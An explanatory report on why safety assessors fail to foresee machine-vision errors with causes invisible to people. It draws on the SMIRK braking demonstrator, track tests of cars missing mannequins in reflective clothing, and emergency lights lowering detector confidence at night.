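# Why people fail to foresee the errors of machine-vision systems when the cause is invisible to human eyes

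## How machine vision works, and where safety assessment relies on human foresight

Machine vision is software that turns camera or other image data into labels, detected objects or actions. It is used, for example, to brake a car for a pedestrian or to sort a hospital's X-ray images. A *classifier* gives a whole image one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "pneumonia". A *detector* marks where objects are in an image and gives each one a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1. Both make mistakes, sometimes because of something that a person looking at the same image cannot see, or sees and thinks harmless. Safety assessment has trouble with such errors because it relies on people to imagine, before the system goes into use, what might go wrong.

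Users of the finished product have a similar problem. Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman argued in *People and AI See Things Differently* (2018) that people form wrong mental models of AI systems because the two perceive the world differently. Passengers in a partly automated car may assume that it detects everything they can see, but many such cars at the time focused on moving objects and ignored stationary ones, such as a stopped fire engine. Safety assessors know far more about the machine than passengers do, but they also start from what human eyes can see.

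### From light to a braking decision

SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it with the full argument for its safety in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, so studying the steps that come before the finished image requires looking at real car cameras.

Light from the street passes through a lens onto a sensor, an array of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements do not distinguish colours (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*), so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters, most often one blue, one red and two green in each block of four. A circuit then reads out the values. In many sensors it does this line by line, so the top and bottom of a picture are recorded at slightly different moments.

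Exposure time, which is how long the sensor gathers light, determines which parts of a scene the camera records. The ratio of the brightest to the darkest value, called the dynamic range, can reach 100,000,000:1 in a real scene, according to *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026). The same paper gives a range of 10,000:1 to 1,000,000:1 for the human eye and 256:1 for an ordinary 8-bit image. Car cameras often merge several exposures to widen the range, but later processing typically cuts the number of bits per pixel again. If the exposure time is poorly chosen, part of the scene falls outside the range in which the pixels respond, and no later step can recover the lost detail. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) simulated this for cars in dim and brighter light. On average, a rule that sets the exposure by the middle of the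 frame did about as well as merging several exposures. According to the paper, merging should still help in certain scenes, but the average does not show this.

An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, adjusts tone, suppresses noise and sharpens edges, all of which change the pixel values. In *AdaptiveISP* (2024), a method for tuning such a processor to object detection, an exposure adjustment multiplies every pixel value by 2^p, so p = 1 doubles the values and p = −1 halves them. The image then often undergoes lossy compression, which discards some of the data to save space. Designers of lossy compression have mainly tried to preserve what looks good to people. In *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment*, Dremin, Kozhemyakov and colleagues (2024) studied how compression affects the recognition of objects, faces and number plates.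 They found that existing measures of image quality tracked the machine results less closely than measures built to predict those results. Two compressed versions of a street scene may therefore look equally good to an engineer and still differ in what a detector finds in them.

The detector receives each image as an array of numbers. SMIRK's simulated camera produces ten images a second, each with 752 by 480 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or a little over a million numbers. The software passes the latest image to the detector only after the radar has reported an object that the car would hit within four seconds. The detector is YOLOv5, a widely used model with 191 layers of arithmetic and about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. The layers compute *features*, which are numerical summaries of patterns in the pixels. These features come from training, and no engineer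 specified them. The detector uses them to propose boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score, and then removes duplicate boxes.

A confidence score is not a guaranteed probability of being right. Developers turn it into a yes or no by setting a *detection threshold*, the score below which the system ignores a detection. Borg and colleagues set theirs at 0.448 because, on 27,843 images held back during development, that value kept false detections within the one per thousand images that their requirements allowed. On new test images, within 80 metres of the car, the same threshold let through 4.2 false detections per thousand images, so the same score no longer meant the same thing in practice. Nearly all of these false detections were cones and spheres marked as pedestrians.

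SMIRK therefore has further checks. A second model, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and a set of rules discards physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If a detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

### What training rewards

During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step so as to shrink a measure of error. For its scores SMIRK uses the standard one, binary cross-entropy:

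L = −[y·ln(p) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the label is "pedestrian" and 0 otherwise, and p is the score. For a real pedestrian, a score of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3. The formula contains only the label and the score, with no term for legs, heads or human shape. Any pattern in the pixels that moves the score towards the label therefore lowers the error, whether or not a person would use that pattern or could even see it.

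Vision researcher Arryn Robbins writes in *AI's vision problem* that many systems would confuse a hairless cat with an elephant because they rely on surface texture, whereas people rely on shape. A model graded only on whether its labels are correct can rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, Amershi and colleagues mention a dog classifier that may learn to recognise huskies by the snow on the ground. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection will not expose this, because the huskies in those pictures also stand in snow.

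### Where assessors rely on their own eyes

An assessor first needs a list of what could go wrong, usually produced by structured brainstorming. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), experts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part and run through guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", asking what each deviation would mean. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed the light from its source through the air to the object, the lens, the electronics and the algorithm, and combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words. The deviations they considered include a surface that reflects no light and a lamp that flickers fifty times a second. Nine experts worked on it for a year, according to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and the checklist has 947 entries.

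Their test of the list is good evidence that foresight works to some degree. Evaluators marked hazards in three public collections of paired images, and the team ran six algorithms that estimate depth from the image pairs. For every algorithm and collection, the error rate was higher inside the marked regions than over the whole image. It was between 1.15 and 1.97 times as high on the two indoor collections. Results on street scenes were more erratic because much of the reference data was missing. But evaluators could mark only what they recognised in the pictures. They set aside 106 of the 947 entries because they could not tell from the test images alone whether those hazards applied, and the comparison does not show how many difficult regions they failed to mark.

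Guide words prompt analysts, who must supply the ideas themselves. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) relies on expert knowledge to define the attributes to which the words apply. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which uses a related method on a medical robot, the result depends on how creatively the analysts think. Similarly, the requirements for SMIRK to recognise pedestrians of any size and any appearance entered the specification after reviewers raised them at an inspection.

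The choice of test conditions further narrows what the safety assessment covers. Borg and colleagues restricted SMIRK to clear daytime weather, an overhead sun and clean sensors, which is reasonable for a demonstrator. Within those limits they varied the pedestrian's starting point, distance, speed, crossing angle and appearance, and the speed of the car. They reduced the resulting 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values. A driver would notice differences in any of these factors, but the list does not include fabric, exposure time or compression settings.

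Labels also make the training data depend on human eyesight. When people draw the boxes on road footage, a pedestrian the annotator overlooks counts as background, and training penalises the model for detecting that person. SMIRK's simulator drew the boxes automatically, but people still wrote the rule for a correct box, which had to contain the entire pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest fit.

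Finally, people look at the failures and decide what they mean. Borg and colleagues examined detections that their scoring rule had counted as false because the predicted box overlapped too little with the true one. In one image, a single pixel below the pedestrian's visible arm had probably made the true box too large. They concluded that braking would have been right if the pedestrian had been on a collision course. That seems correct, and they could conclude it because they could see the explanation in the image. When the detector misses an ordinary person on an ordinary road, a reviewer has less evidence to work with, and may be tempted to attribute the failure to chance or to whatever in the scene looks odd.

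### Edge cases

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman defines an *edge case* as a situation that is missing from a system's training data or too rare in them, whether or not people find it unusual. This report uses his definition from here on, although many people take the term to mean something rare or bizarre. High-visibility construction vests, for example, are an edge case for a system whose developers collected data only on routes that avoid construction zones. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving-car safety for about 30 years, reports that his team found this kind of fault in an early perception system. It had trouble detecting people in the bright yellow clothing they wear to be easier to see, apparently because it had not been trained in rain or near roadworks.

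SMIRK's published counts include a comparable case. The team developed the system on three simulated figures, two men and a woman in casual or business dress, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. The construction worker was the only adult man in that last set, so the results for "male pedestrians" refer only to him. The detector alone missed him in 54 of about 67,600 images. With the anomaly detector switched on, the misses rose to 2,600, while those for the businesswoman rose from 74 to 87. Road workers are a common sight on roads, but this figure was absent from the training data, and the anomaly detector is designed to reject inputs that differ from that data. It is unclear from the counts which feature of the figure triggered the rejections. The system as a whole still met its limit on missed pedestrians.

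Koopman also holds that any mistake without an equipment fault is, by definition, an encounter with an edge case. Defined that broadly, the term explains nothing, because one learns that the data were sparse only after the mistake. Under the narrower definition, a team can check in advance by counting what the data contain. But it has to know what to count, and a team that has never thought about yellow clothing will not count it. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, try to avoid this problem by judging individual images against the distribution of the training data, without a hand-made catalogue of difficult scenarios. They report strong results on standard benchmarks. Combinations of familiar things make any catalogue harder to complete. A stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian are each familiar, but a car should react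 differently to a worker holding the pole than to a passer-by leaning on it. Koopman doubts that more miles of driving data will ever catch all such cases.

### Three senses of "invisible"

The cause of an error can escape people in different ways. The sorting below is this text's own and comes from no standard.

A cause may be *too faint*, meaning that it is present in the image but changes the pixel values too little for people to notice, as slight noise does. Changing the pixel values on purpose and comparing the model's outputs can help find such a cause, but looking harder at the image will not.

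A cause may also be *seen but misjudged*. People can see the yellow raincoat but wrongly assume that it makes no difference to the system or that it helps. They may make the same mistake with reflective clothing, which people wear to be noticed. To find the mistake, testers have to change only that property of the scene, and nobody orders such a test without first suspecting the property.

Other causes are *made in the sensor* as the camera turns light into numbers. A bystander at the roadside can't see them, though they may be obvious in the recording. Wittpahl (2021) describes LED lamps that look constant to a human observer but seem to switch on and off in the camera image. This flicker can make a headlamp look like a turn signal or make traffic signals harder for driver-assistance systems to detect. An IEEE standard for automotive image quality now covers flicker, flare, noise and dynamic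 range. IEEE set up the standard's working group because measurements of image quality were ambiguous for both human and computer vision. To find such a cause, testers have to record real lamps with the actual camera.

Many failures fit under none of these headings. Dense fog hides a pedestrian from both the driver and the camera, and any assessor would think of it. SMIRK has a milder example in pedestrians who are partly outside the frame. The team chose in advance to check this group, and the detector found only 84% of them, compared with 97.9% of all pedestrians. Foresight succeeds in such cases because what is hard for people to see is also hard for the machine to detect. Fog becomes an invisible cause if it is too thin for people to notice in the image but still affects the detector.

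## Automatic braking that misses pedestrians in reflective clothing

On test tracks, some cars have braked for a mannequin in dark clothes but driven into the same mannequin when it wore reflective strips. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so at night it looks bright to a driver, who sits close behind the headlamps. Road workers, police officers and runners wear it for that reason, and a safety assessor would expect it to help a camera behind the windscreen too. Anyone at the track could see the strips, but most people would have misjudged their effect.

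Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness, when automatic braking helps least. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, cite research showing that these systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had no such benefit at night on unlit roads.

### Three cars and four outfits

Kidd and Spivey work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that tests and rates cars. They studied whether brighter clothing and better street lighting would help automatic braking at night. They used three small 2023 SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side of the road.

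The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, three centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints
- white clothing

The layout of the reflective strips comes from research on human vision. People readily recognise a walking person from the movement of the joints alone, an ability called biological motion perception. Strips at places such as the wrists and ankles help people identify the wearer as a person, whereas a bright garment alone may only make the wearer easier to notice.

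Light towers gave the crosswalk an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. Kidd and Spivey tested every combination of outfit, lighting and crossing direction with low beams. They also tested two set-ups with high beams, both with the mannequin in black on an unlit road. Each car made up to three runs per set-up, but the team ended a set-up early if the car clearly was not responding or had nearly stopped twice in a row. The cars made 167 runs in total.

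They measured how much of its speed the car lost before impact:

speed reduction = (speed when braking began − speed at impact) / speed when braking began

A value of 100% means the car did not hit the mannequin, and anything lower means a collision. The averages below, all measured with low beams, come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's summary of the study.

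| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
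| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%, a single run. These percentages do not measure the effect of clothing. On an unlit road with low beams, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so those runs cannot show the effect of reflective material. High beams alone raised the Honda's speed reduction for the mannequin in black from 0% to 40%, and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

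Under the same lighting, changing only the mannequin's clothing changed whether the cars slowed. At 20 lux, the Mazda lost 84% of its speed for the mannequin in black, which would bring a car down from 40 km/h to about 6. When reflective strips were added to the black clothing, it did not slow at all. At the same light level, the Honda slowed for the mannequin in black and in white, but not in either reflective outfit.

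### What the results say about the cause

Brightness alone does not explain this pattern, because the Honda got its best results with white clothing. Retroreflective material in general does not explain it either, because the reflective jacket improved the Mazda's braking on the unlit road and at 10 lux.

Kidd and Spivey say it is unclear why the two cars did not respond, but they guess that the systems may have registered the strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of one human form. This would fit the Mazda, which responded to a large reflective surface on the upper body but not to narrow strips. It fits the Honda less well, unless a bright jacket above black trousers also breaks up the human form. Glare in the camera is another possible explanation.

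Track tests cannot show why a car missed a mannequin, because testers observe only whether the car warns and brakes. The detector may have given the mannequin a low confidence score, or a later step may have discarded a good detection. In SMIRK, for example, the anomaly detector caused most of the misses of the construction worker.

The study also tested only three car models, and each figure in the table averages at most six runs. Kidd and Spivey ran no statistical tests. Some of the numbers look erratic. For example, the Honda braked harder for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, and nobody has explained why. But the Mazda's failure with the reflective strips is hard to attribute to chance. The car did not slow in any of the six combinations of lighting and crossing direction, although it had slowed, on average, for plain black clothing at every lighting level.

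The Forester avoided the mannequin in 52 of 53 runs. In the other run, with reflective strips at 10 lux, it lost more than 80% of its speed before hitting the mannequin. A production car from 2023 could therefore do the task, so the other two cars' failures do not come from a general limit of automatic braking. One collision is not enough to show that strips are a weakness of the Forester as well.

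### Why the ordinary test did not reveal it

In the standard IIHS test, the adult and child mannequins wear a black shirt and blue trousers. Before 2024, the institute published separate ratings for night-time performance. With this outfit, the Forester earned the highest rating, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced". The CX-5 had no night rating. A buyer or assessor who relied on the CR-V's rating would have had no reason to worry about reflective clothing.

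A test that always uses the same outfit cannot measure the effect of clothing. More runs would only give a more precise figure for a black shirt and blue trousers. A standard outfit can therefore hide a *blind spot*, a group of inputs that share some property and on which a system does markedly worse than average. The rating probably left out more than clothing, though. The CR-V also failed to slow for the mannequin in plain black on an unlit road with low beams, and that outfit differs from the standard one mainly in the colour of the trousers.

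Results from different cars are comparable only if the test mannequin stays the same, and its specifications are meant to make it look like a person to several kinds of sensor. But Kidd and Spivey warn that a fixed target may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for it, and recommend adding outfits that change how conspicuous the mannequin is and what shape it seems to have. Greg Brannon, who directs automotive research at the American Automobile Association (AAA), made a similar complaint in Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*. In his experience, carmakers keep getting better at passing the official tests, but their braking systems perform worse outside them.

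Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* includes the manufacturers' replies. Honda said it would analyse the results of the institute's "recent non-standard pedestrian AEB testing" to improve future models. Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Neither company explained the failures. Honda was right that the test was non-standard, but road workers do wear the reflective strips it used.

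A simple test revealed the problem, using an ordinary test track and a mannequin in different clothes, but somebody first had to suspect that clothing might matter. Kidd and Spivey had a reason to. They cite a 2023 study by Charlebois and colleagues for the possibility that conspicuous clothing does not help a camera-based system if the clothing distorts the human form the system is meant to recognize. Specialists had therefore foreseen part of the problem, but Kidd told Streetsblog USA that he was still surprised to see two cars not respond at all.

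### Four cars and real work clothing

The IIHS outfit only approximated what road workers wear. Their reflective strips are usually on bright orange or yellow fabric, and Kidd and Spivey thought that a brighter background might keep the human form intact. AAA, a federation of motoring clubs that sends out roadside-assistance workers, tested real work clothing in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It tested four cars, each with the mannequin in ordinary non-reflective clothing and in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips. The work outfit met Class 3 of the American standard for high-visibility clothing.

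The cars drove at 40 km/h towards a mannequin that crossed at walking speed. At night they used low beams, with no street lighting. If a car gave a warning, the driver released the accelerator within half a second and did nothing else. AAA had dealers calibrate the sensors beforehand, except on the Tesla, whose manufacturer said this was unnecessary. Poor calibration is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. The table shows how many times in five runs each car avoided the mannequin.

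| Car | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

When the mannequin wore ordinary clothing at night, the four cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, or 60%. Automatic braking at night had improved since AAA's 2019 test, when earlier versions of the same models avoided the mannequin in none of 16 runs.

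With high-visibility clothing, the total at night was 13 of 20, slightly better than with ordinary clothing, even though the Accord did worse. The Accord had braked in three of its five runs for ordinary clothing, but it gave no warning and did not brake in any run for high-visibility clothing, and it hit the mannequin at about 40 km/h each time. Anyone who looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that the clothing was harmless or even helped a little.

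Five runs with each type of clothing are few, and the Accord responded in only three of its ten night runs. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would still fall among the five ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. The Accord was also the worst of four cars, and testing four cars makes it more likely that one will show such a pattern by chance. The Malibu's improvement is weaker evidence still, since chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about one time in four. The Accord's result is more credible because another Honda, the CR-V, had also failed to respond to reflective clothing in the IIHS test. However, the two are different models, and it is not clear how much of their braking systems they share.

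In daylight, high-visibility clothing did not make the cars worse at avoiding the mannequin. Three cars avoided it in every run with either outfit, and the Tesla did slightly better with the high-visibility outfit. The Tesla warned the driver in all ten runs but braked automatically only for the high-visibility outfit. With ordinary clothing, the car missed the mannequin by about 20 centimetres or less in three runs, because it slows by itself when the driver releases the accelerator. In the other two runs, it hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h.

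The Accord detected the work outfit in all five daytime runs, so the cut and colour of the clothes did not prevent detection in daylight. At night, headlamps light up the reflective strips, while the fluorescent fabric contributes less because its extra brightness comes mainly from daylight. If the Accord's failure at night was real, reflected headlamp light is therefore a more likely cause than unfamiliar clothing. This is an inference, because AAA did not test the strips and the fluorescent fabric separately.

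### Yellow clothing and missing training data

Koopman's team found a similar-looking problem with bright yellow clothing, but it may have a different cause, a gap in the training data. Koopman mentions the failure to support an example in which fair-weather data includes no people in yellow raincoats. A system trained on that data may learn to classify anything yellow as a road sign, a shortcut that fails when a person wears yellow.

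*Autonomous Safety in Sight* (2020), an article in the software company Ansys' magazine, may be another account of the same failure. A detector that had repeatedly and correctly marked pedestrians along a city street missed a worker at a construction site. According to the article, the training data contained nothing like the worker's neon yellow vest. The article promotes a stress-testing tool from the company that Koopman co-founded, and it reports no counts and no comparison with other clothing. Koopman calls the gap in the training data only the apparent cause. The two accounts make the explanation plausible, but neither describes an experiment that would confirm it.

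Such an experiment would be fairly easy for anyone with access to the system. Developers could count the people in yellow in the training data, add more, retrain the detector and see whether the misses disappear. They could also change only the colour of the clothing in existing pictures and compare the detector's confidence scores.

This explanation does not fit the IIHS results, because the mannequin wore no bright colour, only reflective strips on black. Missing training data might still be involved, since people wearing reflective strips at night may be rare in Honda's or Mazda's data, but outsiders cannot check this. The cars might also have failed because of how the camera recorded the strips or a rule applied after detection. Adding pictures of yellow raincoats to the training data would not help with any of these problems.

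### A test of six more cars in 2026

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a test of six more cars, the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. According to *ADAC-Studie* (2026), a report by the car website ecomento.de, the testers first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid, at night, a mannequin without high-visibility clothing. They then tested the other outfits at that speed.

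Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that all six cars avoided an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Nearly all of them missed an adult in standard reflective workwear or reacted too late to prevent a collision. Every car detected a child in dark clothing, but all except the Mercedes failed when the child wore reflective clothing and a school bag. The Mercedes also had trouble with the adult in workwear.

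Testing each car at the limit of its ability makes the method sensitive, because even a short delay in recognising the mannequin can turn a near miss into a collision. A car that failed here might still have stopped at a lower speed. All six cars coped when the adult mannequin wore the vest, which makes it less likely that they had simply been lucky with that mannequin in the runs that set the limit. Because the test speeds varied, the results cannot be used to rank the cars.

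The difference between the vest and the workwear is the most useful clue so far. A vest covers only the torso, whereas workwear can also have strips on the legs. dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* reports that, according to an ADAC spokesman, the club's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground of causing the failure. This would fit the Mazda's results in the IIHS tests, where a reflective jacket did not prevent braking but strips on the limbs did. It fits the Honda CR-V's results less well, because that car did not slow for the jacket either.

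ADAC also believes that the software that classifies road users is to blame more than the sensors, and that updates could fix many cars. The sample included cars with cameras alone and cars with cameras and radar, so the weakness is not limited to one type of sensor. But Auto.cz notes that ADAC did not establish the cause for any particular car. Koopman also warns that training a system on a known edge case does not always fix the problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

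To find the cause, testers would have to change one property at a time. They could put the same strips on the torso, the arms or the lower legs, use fluorescent clothing without strips, or cover the strips on an otherwise identical work suit. ADAC changed the child's clothing and added a school bag in the same test, and AAA changed both fabric and strips, so neither result shows which change mattered. Manufacturers could also examine the recorded images and confidence scores from the same runs.

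Automatic braking for pedestrians has been compulsory for newly registered cars in Germany since July 2026, but the legal requirements do not cover reflective clothing, according to dpa-AFX. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, considerably widened its range of test situations in 2026, but Auto.cz reports that it still does not vary what the pedestrian wears. A car can therefore score very well in Euro NCAP's tests and still have the weakness that ADAC found.

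Kidd and ADAC advise pedestrians to keep wearing reflective clothing. Avoiding collisions still depends mostly on human drivers, and ADAC judges that the benefit of being visible to them far outweighs the risk that a braking system will fail to respond.

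## Flashing emergency lights and the difference between camera and eye

Emergency lights, like reflective clothing, are meant to help drivers notice something they might otherwise hit. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that in the dark these lights can also lower a detector's confidence that a car is there. In one frame from a Tesla's front camera, a detector called SSD gave a car a confidence score of 0.98. In another frame from the same recording, after the car's emergency lights had come on, the score was 0.03.

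The team, mostly from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, wanted to understand 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles while running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. They had no access to Tesla's detector, so they ran publicly available detectors on footage from commercial cameras.

### How a flash changes the score

Some of the light from a bright lamp scatters inside a camera's lens and lands in the wrong place on the sensor, producing the streaks and patches of colour called lens flare. Lens coatings reduce flare, while manufacturing flaws and fine scratches make it worse.

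The flare from an emergency light comes and goes with each flash, changing the pixel values that represent the car's bodywork even though the bodywork stays the same. Feldman and colleagues compared the car's colours in the two Tesla frames and found that the red and blue light had clearly shifted their distribution. The detector's confidence score changes with the pixel values, and in some frames it falls below the detection threshold. The score recovers when the flash fades and drops again with a later one.

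Timing is the best evidence for this link. The team filmed an emergency light for 30 seconds off and 30 seconds on, then broke each detector's score down into its frequencies. All four detectors' scores had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second when the light was on, but not when it was off. A light sensor pointed at the lamp in a laboratory recorded a peak at the same frequency, a match that darkness alone would not produce.

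The evidence that flare is the cause is weaker. The colour comparison rests on two frames, one apparently picked for its very low score. An emergency light also shines directly on the roof and bonnet, and a camera with automatic exposure may darken the rest of the picture in response to a bright lamp. Both effects would follow the rhythm of the flashes, as flare does, and the experiments do not separate the three. An engineer choosing between a better lens and a different exposure rule would need to know which effect matters most.

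Camera settings also mattered in tests with a phone camera and the detector Faster R-CNN. A slower shutter made the detector's scores less stable, while a higher ISO, which amplifies the sensor's signal, made them more stable. Frame rate made no difference. Overall brightness cannot explain the shutter and ISO results, because a slower shutter and a higher ISO both normally brighten a picture. The paper gives no other explanation.

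### Seven cameras, four detectors and 14 light patterns

The footage came from seven commercial driver-assistance systems: one in a Tesla Model 3, one from an unnamed "manufacturer C", and five dashcams with functions such as lane-departure warnings. Feldman and colleagues used these systems only to record video, and ran four public object detectors, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on the individual frames. All four detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs.

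In the main Tesla recording, a white Honda Civic had its emergency lights off for 15 seconds and on for another 15. With the lights off, the detectors' scores stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes fell below 0.4. A threshold of 0.448, the one SMIRK uses, would have discarded those detections. SSD's scores also dropped below 0.4 on footage from the other cameras.

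The size of the effect depended on the lamp. The team tested two emergency lights with seven flash patterns each. With the blue light, Faster R-CNN still detected the car with a score above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red and blue light, 20% of the detector's scores were below 0.4. Colour is probably not the reason, because blue, yellow and red lights all made the scores vary widely in a separate test. A lower detection threshold would recover some of the missed frames but also produce more false detections.

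The team measured the effect of darkness by placing a phone camera five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and recording ten videos as day turned to night. With the emergency lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lights off, scores stayed high even in the dark, so the problem came from the combination of flashing and darkness. A score of 0.59 would still pass SMIRK's threshold, though, so not every car with flashing lights goes undetected at night.

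The average score also varied with distance and was highest at ten metres. At three metres, the light saturated much of the image, and at 30 metres its glow hid the car. In the worst frames at both distances, Faster R-CNN did not detect the car. The team tested nothing beyond 30 metres. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in about a second, so on a motorway it would have to start braking from farther away.

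### Why tracking did not help

Some driver-assistance systems pass detections to an object tracker, software that links them from frame to frame to work out an object's path. Feldman and colleagues added three trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN, and the scores rose and fell much as before, even though a tracker might be expected to bridge a short gap.

A tracker matches new detections to earlier ones, so it has nothing new to match when the detector finds no car in a frame. At 1.3 cycles per second and the dashcam's 24 frames per second, each cycle lasts about 18 frames, so a drop that takes up a third of the cycle lasts about six frames. A manufacturer could program a tracker to keep a car on record for longer without new detections, but the system might then brake for a car that has gone. The team tested the trackers with only one detector and one recording, so better-tuned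 trackers may do better.

### Why an assessor would miss it

Flashing lights make a car more obvious to a person at the roadside, though they can also dazzle. In *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, computer scientist Earlence Fernandes compares the effect on a camera to temporary blindness in a human. But a driver who looks at a flashing police car remembers that it was there a moment ago, whereas these detectors judge each frame separately. The eye also has a wider dynamic range than the camera, so a person may still make out the dark bodywork beside a lamp that washes it out in the recording.

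A still photograph is a poor way to check for this problem. With the red and blue light, Faster R-CNN's score was at least 0.4 in about four frames in five, so a single random frame would probably not reveal it. Five random frames would all miss the low scores about one time in three. Averaging the scores over the whole video can also hide the low ones.

Part of the cause arises in the camera's sensor. Someone standing 30 metres from the car could see it, but in the worst frame the glow from the emergency lights covers the car. An assessor who visited the scene and then read a summary of the detector's average performance would have no reason to open that frame.

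The usual data would not have drawn attention to the problem either. Feldman and colleagues found that BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, lacked pictures of emergency lights operating at night. Such lights are therefore an edge case, by Koopman's definition, for a detector trained on those images, no matter how often drivers see them.

The test is cheap. The team bought the lights online, mounted them on ordinary parked cars and switched them on and off while the camera and car stayed in place. Testers then need to plot the score for every frame and report how often it falls below the threshold. But as with reflective clothing, someone has to suspect the lights before they would think to run the test.

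### Repairing the image for people and for detectors

Software that removes flare from photographs seems an obvious remedy. Its developers usually judge it by comparing the repaired picture with a clean one. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the highest value a pixel can have in an 8-bit image, and MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two pictures. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Another measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. Neither measures whether a detector finds the car.

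Earlier studies had found that flare-removal methods improved these measures. Feldman and colleagues applied four such methods to YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, then ran detectors on the results. They also tested their own flare remover, or denoiser, and retrained the detectors on night images with artificial emergency lights. The table gives the average confidence scores for cars.

| Treatment | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
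|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Flare7K | 0.30 | 0.57 | not tested |
| Flare7K++ | 0.51 | 0.57 | not tested |
| ILFR | 0.50 | 0.44 | not tested |
| HTNN | 0.49 | 0.59 | not tested |
| New denoiser only | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Retraining only | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| New denoiser and retraining | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

None of the four existing methods raised Faster R-CNN's average score, and the best result for YOLOv3 was a gain of 0.01. Some made detection considerably worse. Three of the four also took at least 40 milliseconds per image, too long for a camera that delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The new denoiser did no better without retraining the detectors. Removing flare can change the pixels in other ways, and a detector that has never trained on the repaired images may handle them badly. That would explain why the denoiser helped YOLOv3 and SSD only after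 retraining, but the study did not test this. Dremin and colleagues found a similar gap for compression.

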